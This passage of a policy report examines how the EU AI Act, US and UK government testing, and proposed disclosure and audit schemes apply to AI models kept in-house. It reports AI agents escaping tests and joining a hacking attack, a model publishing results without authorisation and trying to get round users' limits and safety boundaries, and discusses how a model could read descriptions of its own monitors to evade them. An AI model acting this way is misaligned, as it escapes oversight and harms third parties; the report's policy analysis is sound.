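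## The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act does not clearly state that it covers in-house models, whereas California's law has separate duties for internal use. The Act applies once a company has "placed on the market" or "put into service" an AI model or system, so its coverage of an unreleased model depends on whether use inside the company counts as either.

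The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be $15 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

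### How internal use could count

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as an interface and tools, that let it affect the world. Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place a system on the EU market or put one into service there. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing them on the market.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the provisions that could bring in-house models under the law. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use to a deployer "or for own use in the Union". A company that gives its European staff an in-house coding agent seems to fit that definition. The Act would then cover the agent as a system, but this definition alone would not bring in the model inside it.

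Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if the company that developed it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this the most persuasive argument for applying the Act to models used internally, because a model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work in a company, so nearly every model in serious internal use is part of a system. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion.

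The same recital contains an exception that could decide many cases, though Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. The Act's duties for models do not apply if a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if this use does not affect anyone's rights. A company with an unreleased model would probably rely on this exception.

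### The research exceptions

Article 2(6) exempts a model or system if a company built it specifically for "scientific research and development" and uses it for nothing else. Recital 25 distinguishes this from product-oriented research, which the Act still covers. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows a similar distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation. Under that regulation, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, studying deception by training a small model to deceive would be scientific research, but finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

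The analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific and enormous, as Pistillo acknowledges, and EU data protection law counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. A court that followed data protection law could exempt more of an AI company's research. The company would still have to show that it had developed the model specifically for science and used it for nothing else, which is difficult with a general-purpose model.

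Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover work that the model does for the company, but in practice development and use overlap. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview widely while the company was still developing it, and a company in that position could describe months of ordinary use as testing.

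### The case against coverage

Few people would say a company places a model on the market by letting its own engineers use it. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting systems into service but does not mention putting models into service, and lawmakers may have intended the difference. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from its definition of a general-purpose model. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but not to override them, so Recital 97 may not be enough to bring models that Article 2 leaves out under the Act.

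Pistillo replies that excluding these models would oddly mean that the Act covers an in-house system built on a narrow, less capable model but exempts one built on a powerful general-purpose model. He also considers reading "placing on the market" to include use in the company's own business, as an EU deforestation law does for other goods. He concedes that this would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

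The argument that the AI Act covers unreleased AI is stronger for systems than for models, because one of the Act's articles uses the words "own use" for systems. But the systemic-risk duties apply to models, and the argument for covering unreleased models depends mainly on a recital that contains an exception.

The Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market, even if the company uses it only internally, when it is used for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. What counts as "essential" is open to argument. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it does not appear to have ruled on internal use.

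A restricted release is easier to classify. Supplying a model for use on the EU market in the course of business counts as making it available, even if the company charges nothing and the model is not generally available. If Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a partner for use in Europe, it probably placed the model on the market.

### A model that only writes research code

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, never releases it and uses it only to write research code. Its engineers in Paris use the model through a tool that can edit files and run experiments. The model and the tool together form a system, which the company puts into service when the engineers start using it for real work. Under Recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market unless its work is inessential to the company's products.

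The company could argue that its engineers can write the code themselves. That argument would be reasonable for an assistant they consult now and then, but weak for a model that writes most of the code used to train the next product. Article 2(6) would not help, because building a commercial successor is product-oriented research. Article 2(8) would exempt only the training and testing done before the engineers began to rely on the model. On balance, the Act probably applies.

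If the company does all this work in San Francisco, it does not use the system in the EU, so Article 3(11) does not apply, and without it Recital 97 has no effect. Article 2(1)(c) still covers systems outside the EU if someone uses their output inside it. Pistillo gives the example of a company that shares an in-house system's research output with its European staff, who then use it. If the Paris office ran the code, the system could come under the Act. It is less clear that the duties on general-purpose models would also apply, because Article 2(1)(c) refers only to systems.

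If the code never left the United States, the Act would probably not apply to the model. If the company used the code to train a second model and sold that one in Europe, the Act would cover the second model in its own right, but it would be hard to describe the second model as the "output" of the first. A company could therefore keep a sensitive model outside the Act fairly easily by denying its European staff access to the model and what it produces.

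### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter sets out what signatories do about systemic risk. The duties begin at different times:

| Duty | What a signatory does | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Measures 1.2 and 4.2) | Assesses and reduces systemic risks, and continues developing or using the model only if they are acceptable | Before market placement, and continues for the model's whole life |
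| Serious incident reports (Commitment 9) | Reports events such as serious cybersecurity breaches | Before market placement, and continues for the model's whole life |
| Model Report (Commitment 7) | Gives detailed test results and describes how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models | Only with market placement |
| Independent external evaluators | Has outside experts test a very capable model | Before market placement, as part of preparing for it |

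Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described outside testing as an obligation for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She distinguished this testing from the monitoring that companies must do once a model is on the market. Testing therefore seems to come before launch, but a company that plans no launch has no obvious deadline for it.

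The Code's risk assessments suit changing models better than the states' quarterly summaries do, because certain changes, such as more computing power or access to more tools, trigger a new evaluation. But each company sets its own levels of acceptable risk, and Kwon and Casper point out that it could rate its internal environment as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there. The company also decides whether a change is large enough to require an updated Model Report.

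Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model used only in-house, regulators would mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes and reports of serious incidents, but no Model Report. This conclusion fits a model on its way to market but is harder to defend for one that will never be launched, because the Code applies only to models the Act already covers. If Recital 97 treats an in-house model as placed on the market, the company should have to submit a Model Report too. Otherwise, the company may have no obligations for that model under the Code.

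Model Reports could still reveal something about unreleased models. Under Measure 7.3, a company describes in general terms how it plans to develop the reported model over the next six months, including which other AI models or systems it will use. The report on a released model could therefore mention an in-house research model. But Charnock and colleagues note that the Code does not specify what companies should disclose about internal deployment, so a sentence or two might be enough.

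Under the Act, the Commission may at least learn that a large in-house model exists. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. This would help with the lack of information that state regulators also face. But the Commission's FAQ describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so a company that meant to keep a model in-house could say that it didn't have to notify the Commission.

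*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, and Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter. The Act still binds Meta, which must show the Commission by other means that it complies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission's AI Office can request documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines.

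It sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In one set, it asked developers about security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor models on the market. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

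OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that by October the Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and had asked for more. On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe and which models had caused them. Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to report also misses incidents that a company has not noticed, and Virkkunen said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

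Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they occurred during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. In the official's view, the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

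This policy is sensible but hard to find in the text. A model that escapes from a test has caused harm outside the company, but nobody has supplied it to a customer or put it to the company's own use. Hardwareluxx notes that the exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which gives the Commission some support. OpenAI could answer that it never chose to run such a test. The Commission would have a simpler case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, if OpenAI had placed that model on the EU market by July. The Commission would need the broader reading for the unreleased model that ran the rest.

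In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemptions. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any finding of a breach or any fine under these powers. If it does fine either company, an appeal could let the Court of Justice decide for the first time how far the Act applies to an AI developer's internal activities.

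## Government testing in the United States and Britain

The European Commission can now evaluate a model under the AI Act without the developer's consent. American and British officials have been testing frontier models for longer, but they can do so only when a developer agrees.

### The two testing bodies

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their models before and after release, but the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding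 Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. These terms are well suited to studying hacking and weapons risks. NIST's announcement doesn't mention access to a company's monitoring, session records or staff, so officials probably learn much less about how a model behaves when the company uses it internally.

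By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models "that remain unreleased". NIST did not name these models. They may have been awaiting launch or have gone to selected partners, as Mythos Preview had a month earlier. One could have been a purely in-house model, but NIST presents the agreements mainly as a way to test models before public release.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the government's science department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to demand a model and depends on developers' goodwill. The institute has still found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before launch. Developers sometimes switch off a model's hacking safeguards for the institute, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infosecurity Magazine's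 *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

UK AISI publishes some of its results, usually after a model launches. Its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra appeared about two weeks after the model went on sale. If a model never launched, the institute would have to decide for itself when to publish, and the developer might object to any date it chose.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. Later in November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to evaluation. A guide can help other testers,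 but the public still doesn't know what CAISI found in particular models.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a separate, voluntary route for vetting models and gave agencies 60 days to design it. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and they can jointly choose which partners will get it early.

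The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. Tom's Hardware reports in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that a draft had allowed 90 days of access, and that an early version would have made the vetting mandatory.

The order places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", which may come months before public release, though press accounts often describe them as a review before public release. A restricted release like Project Glasswing would therefore follow the government's review. But if a developer plans to share a model with nobody, there is no release date to count back from. The developer could still ask for a designation or offer access, though nothing requires it to do either.

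The benchmark also measures only hacking. A model that was unremarkable at hacking but excellent at AI research might not qualify, even though companies have a strong reason to keep such a model for themselves.

Agencies finished the framework on time, but the White House did not publish it. The Next Web reported that the framework was unclassified but its benchmarks and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

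The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | CAISI agreements | June 2026 order | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a test | The developer provides a model, usually before launch | The developer asks for a designation, then offers access before sharing the model with partners | The developer provides a model, usually before launch |
| Models within reach | Those of companies with agreements, including some unreleased ones | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Those that developers choose to share |
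| Testers' access | Often with safeguards reduced or removed; classified settings possible | Set by an unpublished framework | Sometimes with hacking safeguards off |
| What the public sees | No recent results on individual models | No benchmark, threshold or framework | Selected results, usually after launch |
| May the company refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model with no planned launch | Possible, never required | Possible, but the 30 days assume a release to partners | Possible, never required |

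A company could therefore offer either government a model like Anthropic's Model 2 for testing, but none of these arrangements requires it to.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The administration intervened in two launches in June, before the framework was ready. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because of the directive on foreign nationals, and Fable 5 had been unavailable for two weeks by 26 June, according to WPXI. That day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to approved partners. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI later put GPT-5.6 Sol on general sale, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2, a successor to Fable 5, in November.

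Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed Amazon's analysis of research on Fable 5. He found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, and said almost nobody in his industry thought the action had a factual basis. Stamos works for an AI security company, and officials may have had classified reasons for the action that nobody outside the government could evaluate.

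Both interventions reduced public scrutiny because researchers and ordinary users had to wait to try the models, but they also temporarily kept some possible attackers from using two models skilled at hacking. Limiting a model's customers doesn't restrict how its developer uses it. Fifteen days after OpenAI announced the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol, agents running on that model inside OpenAI joined the attack on Hugging Face.

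Companies may also not be entirely free to refuse. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* raised this question on the day of the order, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk after the company objected on ethical grounds to some military uses of AI, and Anthropic had sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that officials with a say in who gets early access could use it to punish companies they were in conflict with.

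### How Britain lost access

UK AISI's dependence on goodwill became a problem on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a set of American organisations without letting the institute test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to give more partners access, including foreign ones, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

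On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

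Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* repeats two reasons that a senior American official gave Politico: the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. The first reason has some merit, because a model that finds software flaws is safer to share after the most important systems have been repaired. The official also said this was American policy for every new frontier model. If so, either American agencies finished with GPT-6 Astra in time for the British tests, or the policy was newer than the official implied.

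The British government played down the effect. It said that no country could tackle these risks alone and that it was still working closely with the United States and the companies.

The practical loss depended on how each company released its models. After 22 September, UK AISI could still test the public versions of Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models, but only with their safeguards on. Mythos 5.1 had no public version, so the institute would have nothing to test unless the developer shared it. The same would apply to any in-house model.

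The White House soon reversed its request. Rozen reported the change on 11 October in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, starting from Politico's report. The gap was 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

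NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, when asked whether the arrangement would last, said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Access has resumed for at least one important model. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

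Britain has since asked for more openness without demanding it. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by 10 Downing Street on 1 December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. He also offered companies the institute's help with evaluating their models, but they can decline it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should depend less on early access and do more in other areas, such as research on verifying what AI developers and agents do. That would protect it from another dispute with Washington, but it would not by itself give British testers access to unreleased models.

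### Bills that would make testing compulsory

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further than any of these arrangements. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Officials could demand a model's code and weights, which would give them the white-box access that private auditors seldom get.

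Kwon and Casper use this bill to illustrate unclear scope. Its penalties apply to releasing a system outside the developer's custody, so a company that refused to hand over a model it used only in-house might face no penalty. Like state regulators, officials also could not ask for a model they did not know existed.

Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse in early January unless it does.

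A newer proposal, the American AI Security Act, would make NSA reviews mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the NSA a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment, before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

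This bill also seems to be aimed at products. Gottheimer has said the aim is to look at models "before they're deployed", so the bill's effect on in-house models would depend on whether the law counted internal use as deployment. Even if it did, the review would cover hacking and weapons, and could miss a model that was corrupting its developer's research. The bill is before two House committees and will also lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it.

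On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI also called for compulsory testing, under a national law that would have CAISI test the most powerful models before release, alongside independent audits. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI is motivated by business interests as well as real concern, since compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies over cheaper Chinese rivals. Such a law would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

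The administration may yet look at internal models more directly. Its new AI task force has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has commissioned a study of AI risk that includes "model control and accountability". The task force also said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If the government enforces this, a report could alert it to a model it had never heard of.

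### Legal power, secrecy and political control

A government's greatest advantage over private auditors is that it can require access to models by law, but neither the United States nor Britain has yet given its testers that power.

Governments also know things that private auditors don't. A tester may need to compare a model's answer with secret research to judge whether the answer would help someone build a weapon, and Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the necessary security clearances. Governments can also act on what they learn. British officials briefed Burnham on the GPT-6.2 Astra results before the institute published them, and Britain's cyber agency told organisations to prepare.

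Gottheimer also thinks private testers lack the capacity to replace government reviews, but CAISI has little capacity itself. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's and far less than METR has recently raised. The NSA has far greater resources, but its expertise is in hacking and intelligence, which is different work from investigating how an agent behaves inside a company. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers have to look at every step an agent took, because a correct final answer can hide a serious mistake. METR could do this for the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI supplied transcripts.

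Political control is a more serious weakness. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and influence. Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. The administration is also in a legal fight with Anthropic and might be tempted to use test results against the company.

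Some secrecy is necessary, but Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He says the government should explain its decisions in public. Secrecy also makes political interference harder to detect. When Anthropic removed METR's best evidence from the November assessment, METR could tell readers about the removal. The agreements CAISI has signed, as far as NIST has described them, give CAISI's staff no comparable right.

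## Proposals for disclosure and independent audit

None of the laws or testing agreements sets out in detail what a company should report about a model it keeps in-house. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (spring 2026), Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions that a company should answer. Other researchers have proposed audits to check whether the answers are true.

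### A definition based on the work a model does

Most writers, including Stix and colleagues, call a model internally deployed if only its developer can use it. Charnock and colleagues instead apply the term to any model that a company uses for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape its research, development or infrastructure. Examples are AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. They use "unreleased models" only for those that outsiders can't use.

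The difference matters most after a launch. Under the usual definition, a model no longer counts as internally deployed once it goes on sale, even if the company is still using it to write the code that trains its successor. The company would have to keep reporting what the model does in-house under the new definition.

A definition based on the work a model does leaves out models that nobody is using. Anthropic does not expect to use its Model 1 widely, but a thief could still take its weights. Charnock and colleagues accept that such risks are serious but want researchers to study them separately.

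### The questions applied to OpenAI's long-running model

The questions cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. OpenAI's long-running model, which disproved the Erdős conjecture, is a good test of them because OpenAI has described the model's misbehaviour in some detail. The table shortens the questions and uses only what the company had said publicly by 20 July 2026.

| Category | Question | Public answer | Status |
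|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How is it related to public models? | OpenAI called it general-purpose but did not name its model family | Unknown |
| | How does it score on benchmarks for AI research? | It made a significant improvement in a public contest to train a small language model; no scores on standard benchmarks | Partly known |
| | What share of the computing for running models in-house goes to such models? | No figure | Unknown |
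| | How do its abilities differ from those of public models? | It disproved a famous conjecture and was more persistent than earlier models; no measured comparison in areas such as hacking | Partly known |
| Usage | What tasks does it do? | Mathematics and other open-ended problems; no full list | Partly known |
| | How long does it work without human direction? | Long-running models may work for hours, days or even weeks | Known |
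| | What share of changes to training systems does a human expert review, and how? | No figure | Unknown |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? | A monitor that can pause a run, training to remember instructions, and a better view of long sessions for users | Known |
| | How has the company stress-tested them? | It replayed a small set of past sessions but did not publish the number or the share of bad actions caught | Partly known |
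| | How does it score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor it? | OpenAI built new tests but published no scores | Unknown |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? | No list | Unknown |
| | What rules and reporting channels apply to staff? | A company-wide policy on raising concerns; nothing specific to this model | Partly known |
| | What behaviour does the company watch for, and how will it respond? | Attempts to get round a user's limits or a safety boundary, after which the monitor can pause the session; no stated conditions for withdrawing the model again | Partly known |
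| | How does the company review its practices? | It revised its tests and safeguards after the incidents; no schedule | Partly known |
| | Who has access? | Access is "limited"; no number of staff or level of seniority | Partly known |

OpenAI's statements fully answer two questions, partly answer eight and leave five unanswered. Nearly all the information about safeguards and governance comes from the account OpenAI published after pausing the model. When the company announced the mathematical result in May, most of those answers would have been "unknown".

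Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions that they think would bring large benefits for little burden: how an unreleased model differs from public ones, what behaviour the company watches for, what safeguards it uses, and how much human experts review changes to its training systems. OpenAI fully answered only the question about safeguards. It gave no information about human review, though this information would help outsiders judge whether a faulty model could damage its successor.

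The 15 questions do not include a request for a list of recent incidents, although the paper says elsewhere that such information would help. The most important thing the public knows about this model, its unauthorised publication of results, therefore has no row of its own. It is also unclear whether the model counts as internally deployed under the paper's definition. Mathematics is not a privileged task, and the training contest was part of an evaluation, but OpenAI has not said whether staff used the model for the company's own research.

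### Who would receive the answers

Charnock and colleagues propose that the company publish a general summary and give the details to regulators and trusted evaluators such as METR. For example, the public might learn that a model generates training data, while an auditor would also learn which models train on that data and how much freedom the model generating it has. A company could tell auditors immediately which model family an in-house model belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay.

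Under one proposal, a company would preferably report separately rather than in an extra section of a system card, because a system card might cover only the in-house work that contributed to one launched model. The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose a common reporting format meant to satisfy the rules in California, New York and the European Union. They call for a report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, including an argument that the model is safe to use. Under this proposal, Anthropic would have had to report on Mythos Preview as soon as staff began using it. Charnock and colleagues would let the length of a report depend on how much the risk has grown, so a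 company could mostly reaffirm its earlier argument if little had changed.

The weakest part of the plan is the division between public and private information, because a company could follow the plan and still tell the public very little. Charnock and colleagues would let each company decide what to publish until the risks of disclosure are clearer. They also suggest that figures on human review, one of their four priorities, may belong in private summaries to regulators.

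### Objections to disclosure

Disclosure could expose companies' trade secrets. Information about a model's family or computing power could alert competitors to a new training run, and a description of how staff use the model could reveal useful methods. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can publish rounded or delayed information and share the rest under confidentiality agreements. They add that companies already disclose similar information. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex to debug the training of a new Codex model, and Anthropic reported an average fourfold gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview.

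Both of those disclosures make the company look good, so they do not show that it would willingly publish less flattering ones. The facts most useful to outsiders may also be the most useful to competitors, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment.

The security objection is stronger, because a precise description of a company's monitors or its defences against theft would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can safely publish most of what they do to shape a model's behaviour in training, but should share details of the safeguards that catch violations only through secure channels. Even then, any regulator or auditor who receives those details could leak them. Delaney and Acharya report that in July 2025 a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

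Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that remote evaluations are vulnerable to theft and tampering. They preferred on-site evaluations but considered them unfeasible at the time. METR has since worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so on-site access is possible for at least a few people. Brundage and colleagues describe another option, running tests inside protected hardware that hides the model from the evaluators and the tests from the company. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

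Disclosure could also speed up competition. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors might move theirs too. Charnock and colleagues would give such figures only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality. They consider the remaining danger minimal because disclosure would improve oversight, but better oversight of one company does not stop another from reacting to what it learns. Stix and colleagues take the danger more seriously and would give the public only an outline of a company's safety arrangements. The risk of faster competition is a good reason to keep some figures from the public but a poor one to keep them from a regulator.

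Another worry is that a misaligned model could use the information to evade checks. Models learn from text on the internet, and many agents can search it, so a published description of a monitor might reach the model it monitors. Charnock and colleagues again answer that companies can keep the specifics private. Their answer overlooks that a model used inside the company may be able to read those specifics anyway. OpenAI lets employees give in-house models access to the company's code and Slack messages, which probably describe its monitors better than any public report would. Restricting what the model can read inside the company would prevent evasion better than withholding a summary from the public.

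The paper does not estimate what reporting would cost. Its authors expect the main expense to be initially listing every model used for privileged tasks, after which a company could reuse its system cards and the summaries it already sends to regulators. The savings may be smaller for a model with no planned launch, since it may have no system card. Significant changes could also trigger frequent reports, and the authors concede that companies might rush them. Still, if a company cannot easily list the models doing its most sensitive work, making that list is worth the expense.

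Finally, a company may stop looking for faults if it must disclose them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers could keep embarrassing findings confidential, though they accept that a regulator might still object to what it reads.

They also acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify a report. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement would stay on record and could count against them later. This is too optimistic about unreleased models. Users may discover a false statement about a public model as soon as they try it, but one about an in-house model can go undetected until somebody gets access to the company's records.

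### Auditing a company that may have hidden models

Brundage and colleagues propose giving outsiders that access through what they call frontier AI auditing. Independent experts would use private information to check a company's safety and security claims, and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The auditor would examine the whole company, as METR did in its pilot. Otherwise, the auditor could find the main product well controlled and miss an internal tool with much broader permissions. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness".

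They describe four levels of assurance, with rough cost estimates that they consider very uncertain:

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can use | Would the audit find a hidden model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model and a few private documents | Unlikely, because the auditor mostly trusts what the company says |
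| 2: moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Deeper access to important systems, samples of logs, records of computing use and staff interviews | Not reliably; the audit can miss undisclosed training runs and systems |
| 3: high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | Yes, if the model needed a major training run and the computing records are sound |
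| 4: very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware and several independent teams | Yes, even if the training run was fairly small and the company tried to hide it |

To find an unannounced model, the auditor has to check how the company has used its computing power. If the models on the company's list account for only four-fifths of the work its chips have done, the auditor can ask what used the rest. The auditor doesn't need to know the model's name or purpose, or even that it exists.

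Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Neither level would reliably reveal a model that a company chose not to mention. In January 2026, they thought the third level might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if companies and funders soon started investing seriously in the methods.

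The estimated costs are small for the companies concerned. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI.

### What would start an audit without a launch

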